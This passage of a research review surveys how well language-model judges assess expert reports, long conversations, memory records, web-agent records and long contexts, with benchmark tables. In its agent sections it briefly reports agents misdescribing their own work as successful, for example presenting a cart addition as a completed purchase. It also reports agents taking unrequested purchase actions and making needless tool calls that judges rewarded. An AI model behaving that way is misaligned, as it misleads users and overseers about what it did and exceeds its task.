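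*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* repeated its main comparison with six judge configurations and found agreement between 51.5% and 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the highest agreement, and with reasoning it reached 53.3%. On DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human labels on individual facts slightly better (macro-F1 of 0.89) than two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.87) and Qwen 3.8 Max (0.84).

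The choice of judge mattered much more in a study of finance. For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had eight finance experts grade 32 AI-written reports on companies' shares as poor, fair, good or excellent on four qualities, including analytical depth and the quality of assumptions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate also varied with the system that wrote the reports, from 50% for Grok to zero for Perplexity. Rank correlations also favored GPT-5, so differences in strictness alone probably do not explain its lead. But Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it did best on these 32 reports, so its agreement on new ones may be lower.

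Disagreement among experts could make improvements in judges hard to detect. If 70% of experts prefer the same report in a typical pair, no judge can match more than 70% of individual verdicts. An improvement from 66% to 69% would then close most of the remaining gap, but a test with a few hundred pairs could not detect it reliably. Narrow questions on which experts mostly agree, such as whether a report covers a given fact, leave more room for measurable improvement. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026 as judges.

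## Judging long conversations and agent records

The request in a conversation keeps changing, whereas a report answers one fixed request. A user may set a rule at turn 3 and relax it at turn 17, so a judge has to work out which instructions still apply before it can assess the reply at turn 40. A reply that breaks one of those instructions may look good to a reader who has not seen the earlier turns.

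One early mistake can determine the correct verdict on a long conversation. If a model mistakes a user's monthly income for yearly income at turn 2, the next thirty replies may be clear and consistent, but every budget in them will be wrong. A judge that scores the conversation on overall impression would probably rate it highly. An agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, can fail in the same way. If it orders the wrong product at step 4, careful work afterward doesn't make the task a success.

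### Two-turn dialogues

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used very short conversations. Each of MT-Bench's 80 dialogues has two questions, and the second builds on the first. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

At first, the researchers gave GPT-4 the two turns in separate prompts. It had trouble locating a model's earlier reply, and in one case it judged wrongly because it referred to the wrong text. Putting both complete conversations in one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced the problem.

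On second-turn replies, GPT-4 agreed with human labelers, mostly graduate students, in 85% of cases where both picked a winner. The labelers agreed with one another in 82% of such cases. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 67%, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 agreed with people equally often on the first turn, so one extra turn did not make judging noticeably harder. However, the six models being compared differed widely in quality, and agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

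### A yes/no question for each conversation

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns in which the final reply depends on something earlier. In some, the model must obey a standing instruction, such as never recommending films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. In others, it must remember a personal detail, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy when the user later asks for dessert recipes. In the rest, it must return to an earlier version of a document after several edits, or stand by its own earlier advice when the user contradicts it.

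When GPT-4o or Claude read the whole conversation and applied general pass criteria, it agreed with human raters on only 37% of replies. The raters passed about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judges must therefore have passed at least half of the bad replies, or about 80% of them if they also passed all the good ones.

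These cases were unusually hard for the judges because the researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed, and both judge models were among the six. GPT-4o's own replies passed only about one time in eight, so as a judge it had to detect mistakes that it usually made itself. The conversations average only 1,232 words, so length was not the main difficulty.

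Human annotators then wrote a yes/no question for each conversation. For the nut allergy, the question was whether any suggested dessert contains nuts. Agreement rose to 94%, and the judge ranked the six models in the same order as the human raters.

With these questions, the judge needs only the final reply, because an annotator has already read the conversation, found the fact that matters and turned it into a test of that short reply. The 94% is therefore evidence about short checks, and it is somewhat inflated because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out cases where current models could not answer the yes/no question. The method suits a fixed set of test conversations. Writing one example took 74 minutes on average, even with a machine-written draft, so a developer could not do this for thousands of new conversations a day.

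### Constraints that the user never repeats

Some earlier remarks matter even though the user never asks about them. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and wants few distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a popular TV series. A good reply takes the exam into account, even though the question doesn't mention it.

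They inserted such remarks into long dialogues from LoCoMo, an older memory test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, took the remark into account in 26% of cases but scored 72% on LoCoMo's factual questions.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had agreement scores of 0.80 and 0.82 with two human annotators, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. Some of that gap may come from human error. In one case, the dialogue put a charity race on a Saturday, but the reference answer put it on a Sunday. The judge detected the discrepancy, but both annotators relied on the reference and marked an answer wrong.

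But the judge's prompt contained the relevant excerpt, so it did not have to read the long dialogue either. When the same model had to answer the questions from the full dialogue, it took the remark into account only 25% of the time. A judge without the excerpt would also have to find the remark, so the agreement scores probably overstate how well it would do.

Li and colleagues also replaced the judge with GPT-4o, and the average scores of six Qwen models changed by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Those averages match the models' results on LoCoMo's factual questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about unstated constraints. Two judges can give similar averages while disagreeing about many individual replies.

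### Memory records of up to 128,000 tokens

Many assistants update a running summary, or memory, of a long conversation instead of rereading the whole conversation at every turn. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell good updates from bad ones. The judge receives the original material, two records of how a model's memory changed, and the result each record led to, and picks the better record. The benchmark has 2,400 pairs, 800 for each of three tasks, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

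In the first task, a model answers a question about a long text. The researchers created bad records by removing the evidence from the text before the model read it or by adding redundant material to a good record.

The second task uses dialogues, including some from LoCoMo. The good record comes from a memory system that processed every turn and reached the right answer. For the bad record, the researchers made the system skip updates on some turns. This sometimes led to a wrong answer, and sometimes to a right answer with an incomplete or poorly organized memory.

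In the third task, a model writes a long text in steps, and the memory is what it has written so far. The researchers produced the bad version by altering or dropping some of the model's instructions. In one example, the user asks for a year of restaurant menus with an autumn festival in weeks 15 and 16, and the bad version leaves the festival out.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the 13 judges and the average for all 13. Guessing would score 50%, but weak judges can score lower because verdicts that a program could not read count as errors.

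| Judge | Questions on long texts | Dialogue | Long writing | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9% | 68.3% | 87.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 67.1% | 79.0% | 71.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 69.1% | 56.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 51.0% | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 44.4% | 38.2% |
| Average of 13 judges | 60.8% | 50.1% | 67.6% | 59.5% |

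Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 74.75%. Dialogue was the hardest task for all 13 judges, though for Claude it was only slightly harder than questions on long texts. Tang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of dialogue to having to track how the state of a conversation changes. Newer open models often beat older, larger ones, and even the small Qwen3-4B scored 52.4%, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B.

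Claude's 68.9% on long texts averages two very different results. Claude picked the right record in more than 90% of pairs when the bad one lacked the evidence, but in only about half when the bad one contained redundant material. On dialogues with the Mem0 memory system, it was right on 64% of pairs where the bad record led to a wrong answer and on 46% where both answers were right. With A-Mem, it did better when both answers were right (84%, against 71%). The results on long texts suggest that judges rely heavily on the final answer, but the dialogue results are mixed. Such reliance would be a problem for a developer who wants to reward good memory updates, because a model with a poor memory can still answer a question correctly.

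The labels come from how the researchers built the pairs, not from human preferences. That is reasonable when the evidence is missing. But when a record merely repeats itself, a person might not strongly prefer either one, so a score near 50% is less worrying.

The next table gives accuracy by context length. The second row is a calculation of what Claude would score if its accuracy on each kind of pair did not change with length.

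| Judge | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 79.7% | 78.3% | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude, if length had no effect | 70% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 69.0% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8% | 63.6% | 76.7% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 44.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 28.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% |

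Several judges did better at 32,000 tokens than at 8,000, although Tang and colleagues write that performance "invariably declines" with length. The mix of pairs explains part of this. Records with redundant material make up 29% of the shortest pairs and only 15% of those at 16,000 tokens. Claude scored about 2 points above the expected values in the calculated row at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and 5 points below them at 128,000, so length seems to have lowered its score by about 7 points. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell far more, but the exact figures are uncertain because its scores by length average 52.9%, while its main result is 57.6%.

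The researchers also swapped the order of the two records to see whether open models would keep their verdicts. Several models' verdicts became unstable beyond 32,000 tokens. Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air gave the same verdict in both orders on 63% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B on 39%, compared with 50% for random choices. Short topic labels on the memory entries helped, raising GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 62% to 76% in one test on dialogues, perhaps because a judge can use the labels to find the relevant entries.

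### Records of web agents

An agent's record lists its actions, its stated reasons and what it saw after each action. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records of four models doing tasks on websites, such as finding a product or updating a work schedule. Six experts decided whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two of them labeled, they agreed 89% of the time.

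Most of the judges received the agent's actions and reasons but only the final page, as a screenshot or a text description. A judge that was given every page would need a much longer prompt. The agents' input could reach 40,000 tokens at a single step, so a full record of 20 steps could run to several hundred thousand tokens.

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%. GPT-4o had the highest, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it judged successful had failed. Lù and colleagues conclude that judges are not yet a reliable way to assess agents.

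The precision is low partly because only 295 of the 1,106 attempts in the test set succeeded. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it passed 13% of the failures and rejected 17% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 85%, well above the 70% that GPT-5 reached on FACTS Grounding. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the same error rates would give a precision of 86%. Still, if a developer trained a model on the attempts that GPT-4o passed, 30% of the training examples would be failed attempts.

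The errors also varied between agents. On one group of tasks, GPT-4o as judge gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 52.6%, compared with the experts' 33.3%, and gave itself 50.0%, compared with their 42.3%, so it ranked the two agents in the wrong order. Automatic rules, the usual alternative, were instead too strict and recognized only 56% of the successes. One rule rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the name of the park.

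Many of the judge's errors came from relying on the agent's own account. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another case, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge's explanation referred to a completed purchase.

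Giving the judge more information did not reliably improve its precision. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the screenshot and the text description. An older judging method, which summarizes the changes on every page for Llama 3.3 70B, had a precision of 52.5%. The same model reached 67.7% with a simpler prompt and only the final page. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how they turn the judge's output into a pass or fail, so the summaries may not be the cause of the lower precision.

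The judges were good at spotting agents that got stuck in loops. GPT-4o found 97% of these cases, and 80% of its flags were correct. It was much worse at identifying actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for. The experts found such actions in 72 of the test records, while GPT-4o flagged about 860 records, including 66 of the 72. That many false alarms would be a serious burden in automated safety audits, which search large numbers of records for rare misconduct.

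### Comparing two agent records

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges two records of the same task and asked which was better. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs that test planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and handling of tasks that the available tools can't help with. The records are long because the tasks took many steps, whereas tests such as Long-RewardBench often extend texts artificially.

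About 70% of the records come from ordinary attempts by different models. The researchers created the rest by adding faults, such as a tool call that repeats a failed request unchanged. A panel of language models chose the better record in each pair, so the benchmark mainly measures agreement with other model judges. Two people also compared 291 pairs and agreed with each other at kappas of 0.71 to 0.86, but these figures don't measure their agreement with the panel.

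Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Rankings varied by task. GPT-5 was best on unsafe requests, with 84.8%, although that result is based on just 51 pairs. It scored only 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks with several user turns.

Accuracy was fairly stable up to 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for pairwise judges. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a pairwise prompt contains two full records, while pointwise reward models process one at a time. However, the longest record in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are much shorter, so the results above 32,000 tokens probably come from few pairs.

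The pattern is different when records are grouped by turns instead of tokens. General-purpose language models, which judged in pairs, scored 60% on records with up to five turns, 72% on those with 16 to 20 and 66% on those with more than 30. The pointwise reward models scored 57%, 65% and 52%, so they did worst on the records with the most turns. The groups also contain different tasks. Many of the shortest records come from tasks that the tools can't help with, which may be hard for reasons other than the number of turns.

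Wang and colleagues describe several recurring errors but don't give their frequency. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that just answered the question. They also rewarded agents for retrying a failed call, even when the retry was identical and bound to fail again. If developers used these verdicts for training, agents could learn to make needless calls.

Judges made other errors because they lost track of the conversation. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges sometimes favored the agent that completed the original plan. In long records, judges often failed to penalize an unsafe action at the end if many helpful turns came before it.

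A judge with these faults can still be useful for choosing among several attempts. In a separate test of tool use, an agent tried each task four times and a judge picked one attempt. Random choice scored 49.3%, Qwen-Plus scored 55.1%, and a perfect judge would have scored 61.5%, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. Llama 3.2 8B, which had scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench, did no better than random choice.

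## Experiments that lengthen the context

Long and short agent records come from different tasks, so a judge may do worse on the long ones for reasons other than length. Comparisons of reports and essays have the same weakness. On LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length on some datasets but not others, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found different trends for different reward models. Researchers can better isolate the effect of length by keeping the task the same and making the context longer.

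### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests judges on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each item has a question, a context and candidate answers. The judge picks the better of two answers in 1,000 items and ranks two to four answers in another 900. It also has to explain its verdict.

The questions and contexts come from older tests of long-context reading and cover seven kinds of task, including questions about documents, summaries, code and safety. Language models wrote the candidate answers. In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both answers, but the researchers degraded its input for one of them, for example by cutting part of the context or adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text.

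In a first experiment, four open judges compared pairs of answers to questions about a single document and to artificial reasoning problems. Each of seven length ranges had 150 pairs. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B was almost perfect on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems.

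The results for pairs from all seven tasks are less dramatic. The table gives accuracy to the nearest percent, and its last two rows show judges after the long-context training described below.

| Judge | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
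| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60% | 52% | 55% | 53% | 65% | 87% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, trained | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |

Llama 3.3 70B was right on 75% of these pairs at 4,000 tokens, so the collapse at that length seems specific to the two tasks in the first experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best on the longest contexts. Extra text is unlikely to make judging easier, so the longest items are probably easier for other reasons. The mix of tasks changes with length. Safety questions and summaries make up 60% of the benchmark's items at 4,000 tokens, while at 128,000 there are no safety questions and almost half the items are document questions. The table is therefore better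 for comparing judges at one length than for measuring how one judge's accuracy changes with length.

### Automatic labels and missing verdicts

The correct verdicts in Long-RewardBench come from automatic metrics instead of human readers. For summaries, Tang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Road deaths fell by 30 percent", the false answer "Road deaths rose by 30 percent" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. The accurate answer "Fatalities dropped by almost a third" shares only one and scores 0.17.

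In most pairs, the better answer scored 40% to 80% higher, which should prevent some labeling errors. But the gap in the example is much larger, and the label would still be wrong. Wrong labels lower the score of any accurate judge. They could also create a false length effect if they are more common in tasks that dominate at certain lengths.

The chance level for rankings is unclear too. Tang and colleagues define the ranking score as the share of answers that the judge puts in the right position. A random order would average 33% with three answers and 25% with four, but the chance levels they list, 16.7% and 4.2%, are the probabilities of getting the whole order right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% with three answers and 8.6% with four. If the written definition is correct, it did far worse than chance on both.

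Many of the low scores on pairs can't come from guessing. A judge that guessed would get about 75 of 150 pairs right, so a score of 0% almost certainly means that the judge gave no usable verdicts. Unusable verdicts count as errors here, as they do on LongJudgeBench.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.5% at 128,000 tokens. It could have given a verdict on 73% of the pairs and guessed each time, or given a verdict on half of them and been right 73% of the time. Tang and colleagues describe scores below 50% as near-random, but the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a developer because a program can detect a missing verdict and run the judge again, but it can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one.

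Some missing verdicts result from small context windows. Gemma 2 27B can read only about 8,000 tokens, so its 0% on longer contexts does not show how well it judges. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found on three benchmarks that judges were more accurate when the whole prompt fit in the window than when it had to be cut. Even on prompts that fit, most judges did not match the best previously reported judge.

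Tang and colleagues also describe two common failures in the judges' output. Sometimes a judge ignored the required format or the context. Other times its explanation contradicted its verdict, as when a judge argues that the first answer is better and then chooses the second. A judge that contradicts itself this way may have understood the context, so these models' scores may underestimate how well they read long texts.

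### Training a judge for length

Enlarging the context window was not enough to fix these problems. Tang and colleagues extended the window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge model, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in two ways. They used YaRN, which rescales the model's position encodings to cover longer inputs without further training, and ordinary training on long examples. Both methods helped somewhat on long contexts but made the judge much worse on RewardBench, a test with short texts. Their explanation is that these methods let a judge take in more text without teaching it to base its verdict on the relevant parts.

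Their own method, LongRM, has two stages. The first needs correct verdicts on very long contexts, which even strong models don't give reliably. Tang and colleagues therefore get the verdicts from short excerpts:

1. Weaker models answer questions about long contexts, which produces answers of varying quality.
2. The researchers reduce each context to the passages needed to judge the answers.
3. A stronger model reads only those passages, the question and a known good answer. It scores each candidate answer for qualities such as faithfulness and helpfulness, and explains the score.
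4. The researchers put the discarded text back until the context reaches its full length, up to 128,000 tokens, and keep the verdict unchanged.
5. The judge learns to produce that verdict from the full context. Short examples in the training data help it keep its existing skills.

For the charity's question, the stronger model might get three passages about one city, while the judge in training would get all twenty reports. The method works only if the discarded text is irrelevant. If another report contradicted one of those passages, the stronger model's verdict would be wrong for the full context, and the judge would learn to overlook the conflict.

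The second stage teaches the judge to write explanations that match its verdicts. Several strong models score each candidate answer separately. The explanation that goes with the most widely shared score becomes the preferred example, and two that go with outlying scores become rejected examples. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (p − r) − γ)

Here p is the average log-probability per token that the judge assigns to the preferred explanation, and r is the same average for the rejected ones. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the difference between p and r counts, and γ is the margin by which the preferred explanation should outscore the rejected ones. Because p and r are averages per token, a long explanation has no automatic disadvantage. For each model, the two stages together took at most 36 hours on eight A100 chips.

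On all pairs, Qwen3-8B rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.1%, and Con-J-Qwen2-7B rose from 30.7% to 58.4%. On RewardBench, Qwen3-8B lost about three points and Con-J-Qwen2-7B barely changed.

Much of the improvement probably comes from giving verdicts in a usable format. At 128,000 tokens, Con-J-Qwen2-7B rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, and it could have gained the first 49 points by guessing in the right format. Reward models that output only a number can't make formatting errors, and they gained much less. For one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, the published results by task imply about 72% on pairs both before and after training, which is also well above the trained judges in the table. A developer who needs a choice between two answers but no explanation may therefore do better with such a model.

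Tang and colleagues also used a trained judge to select examples for training other models. Llama 3.1 8B's average on LongBench, a test of long-context reading, rose from 35.0 to 35.9 with the trained judge's selections and fell to 34.6 with the untrained judge's. These differences are small compared with the judge's own improvement.

### The November 2026 retest

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran newer judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. There were 59 pairs at 4,000 tokens, 59 at 8,000, 57 at 16,000, 51 at 32,000 and 17 at 64,000. The judges included general language models and fixed-option "decision models" such as Jev. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, rejects inputs over 65,536 tokens, so the table covers the 216 pairs it accepted. The number of pairs at each length is in brackets.

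| Judge | 4,000 (59) | 8,000 (59) | 16,000 (48) | 32,000 (41) | 64,000 (9) | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 85% | 85% | 77% | 80% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 71% | 65% | 73% | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73% | 76% | 75% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78% | 66% | 67% | 61% | 78% | 69% |
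| Kev-4B | 78% | 59% | 56% | 56% | 44% | 63% |

GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81% with no clear decline. Without reasoning, it was right on 84% of the pairs at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and 82% of those at 32,000 and 64,000. The longer group has only 50 pairs, so these results are compatible with a true drop of up to about 14 points.

Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78% to 44%, but the 44% is based on four correct verdicts out of nine, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 73%. The drop between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens is better evidence of a decline, because there are 59 pairs at each length. Haiku 5.5's accuracy stayed about the same until 16,000 tokens and then fell, with 29 correct verdicts on the 50 longest pairs in the table.

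The length labels are also rough. The bucket sizes show that only eight of the 27 pairs that exceeded Kev-4B's 65,536-token limit were labeled 64,000. The other 19 were labeled 16,000 or 32,000, so some contexts are much longer than their labels. Subramanian's totals for all 243 pairs imply that GPT-5.6 was right on 83% to 89% of these 27. This is further evidence that GPT-5.6 can judge long contexts, although the pairs were probably easy, like the longest ones in the original study, since Haiku 5.5 was right on about 90% of them.

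Opus 5.5's 72% is surprising because it scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, which uses short texts, and was ten points above GPT-5.6 without reasoning there. The automatic labels may partly explain the lower score, since a careful judge loses points whenever it correctly rejects an answer with the higher metric score.

Missing verdicts still distort some scores. The decision model d1-ultra has a window of only 32,000 tokens, so it scored 0% at 64,000 tokens and 45.9% overall. It scored 73.8% on the pairs it could read.

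The retest shows that judges can now score above chance at 4,000 tokens. Subramanian did not retest the four original judges, so the new results don't overturn the findings about them. The retest's longest bucket is also half as long as the original's. Kev-4B's results suggest that small judges still lose accuracy on fairly short contexts.

### Checking summaries of novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests judges on the same task at four lengths. The judge reads consecutive chapters of a novel and a summary of them, scores the summary's consistency with the text from 0 to 5, and lists any errors. A score below 3 counts as a verdict that the summary contains errors. Half of the 600 test summaries do contain errors. Language models made some of these on their own, and the researchers inserted the others. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries and agreed closely. The table gives balanced accuracy,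 with lengths in Qwen3 tokens.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

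The paper describes a downward trend among both open and commercial models, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not decline. GPT-5.2's dip at 100,000 tokens may be chance, since that group has only 100 summaries and the confidence interval runs from 65% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each lost more than eight points. The summaries also grow from about 900 to 1,500 words, so the longer tests involve more claims as well as longer sources. This makes DeepSeek-V4-Flash's steady results more impressive, but also means source length may not explain the other models' losses.

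DeepSeek-V3 may have lost accuracy partly because of where the cutoff was set on the 0-to-5 scale. Its published scores imply that at 100,000 tokens it judged about 98% of one class of summaries (either the sound or the faulty ones) correctly, but only about 36% of the other. A different cutoff might recover some of the loss. Sonnet 4.5 made errors about equally often on both classes, so moving the cutoff would probably help it less.

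Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0% at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The researchers read all the outputs that lacked a valid score and found that the model had either repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel instead of checking the one it was given. This supports the interpretation that Long-RewardBench's lowest scores reflect missing verdicts.

Training helped here too. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens rose from 48% to 76%, even though its training examples were no longer than about 36,000 tokens. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with how the researchers inserted errors, but a version trained only on summaries written by other models, without inserted errors, still reached 71%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 31% at 100,000 tokens even after training.

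### Reading more and writing more

A judge that must list every error has to write a longer list for a longer text. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) tested how length affects such judges, using machine translations in which professional raters had marked the errors. They gave judges the translations in segments averaging 103 tokens, as whole documents averaging 507, and in groups of five documents averaging 2,713. Because the translations and human labels stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of length than Long-RewardBench or LongNovel.

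The judges found fewer translation errors when they received more text at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became less accurate at ranking translation systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of errors averaged about 300 tokens when it checked a whole document at once, but about 1,000 when it checked the same document in segments. Domhan and Zhu suggest that the lists are shorter because models are used to writing short replies, since 99% of replies in a large collection of chats were under 516 tokens.

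When the judges were then given the full document but asked about one sentence at a time, the decline largely disappeared. This suggests that they could read the longer text but did not write enough about it. Giving them five examples of similar length hardly helped. Asking about each sentence can miss whole sentences that a translation omits, because the translation then contains nothing to ask about.

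For some models, reading a long input is still part of the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered exam questions padded to 30,000 tokens. It could still repeat all the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and when the padding was hidden from the model's attention. Hidden padding can't draw attention away from the relevant text, so the thinning of attention described earlier can't be the whole explanation. The test used ordinary exam questions, though, and a small, old model.

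Some developers also lengthen the context by grading many items in one conversation to save tokens. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that earlier verdicts of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" changed the probability of a "no" on the next item by about five percentage points on average. The change was larger for items on which the judge was already uncertain. Fifty earlier turns had no more effect than five, so the effect depended on the content of the conversation rather than its length. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the problem.

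### Beyond 128,000 tokens

The longest inputs in these judging experiments are in LongNovel's top group. Qwen3 and GPT-4o split Chinese text differently, so these inputs average 100,000 tokens by Qwen3's count and 140,000 by GPT-4o's, with a maximum of 187,000. Even that maximum is less than a fifth of a million-token window. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no decline up to that length, but Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to lose about seven points at 128,000 tokens on MemoryRewardBench.

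Researchers have tested tasks other than judging at greater lengths. *Gavel* (2026) tests how well models write summaries of 100 court cases, 20 at each of five lengths from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tests how well models find facts and draw conclusions from them. It varies the input from 10% to 100% of each model's context window and places the relevant facts at ten depths.

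Tang and colleagues' padding method could extend tests of judges to contexts of 512,000 tokens or more. A researcher could have people label answers against a short excerpt, then add unrelated documents until the context reached the desired length. The correct verdict would be the same at every length, provided that none of the added documents affected the answer.

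## Experiments that change order or padding but not quality

Most of the experiments so far need a correct verdict for each item, from a person, an automatic metric or the way the researchers built the item. Researchers don't need one if they change only something that doesn't affect quality. For example, swapping the order of two summaries doesn't change which one is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that picks a different summary after the swap is therefore wrong at least once.

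If one text is better and the judge has to pick a winner, exactly one of two contradictory verdicts is wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on a share f of pairs therefore has an accuracy, averaged over both orders, of at most

1 − f/2

For example, a judge that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs can be right at most 80% of the time.

Researchers measure answer-order bias by swapping the candidate answers, and the source-position effect by moving the relevant passage within the sources. Moving the passage can affect a judge even when it grades only one answer. Uneven attention could contribute to both effects.

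### Swapping long texts

Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts in each pair in LongJudgeBench's two pairwise datasets, creative writing and medical reviews. They call a pair contradictory if the judge picks the same position both times. Their percentages are consistent with 263 creative pairs and 90 review pairs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the judge's accuracy on the creative pairs where it picked the same text both times.

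| Judge | Contradictory, creative writing | Contradictory, medical reviews | Accuracy, all creative pairs | Accuracy, consistent creative pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% | 63.9% | 68% |
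| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% | 61.6% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 55.9% | 57% |

A judge that chose at random would give inconsistent verdicts on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 78.7% is far above that, so it must often have chosen by position. Rates below 50% are harder to interpret, because a judge may also give inconsistent verdicts on texts it rates as equally good.

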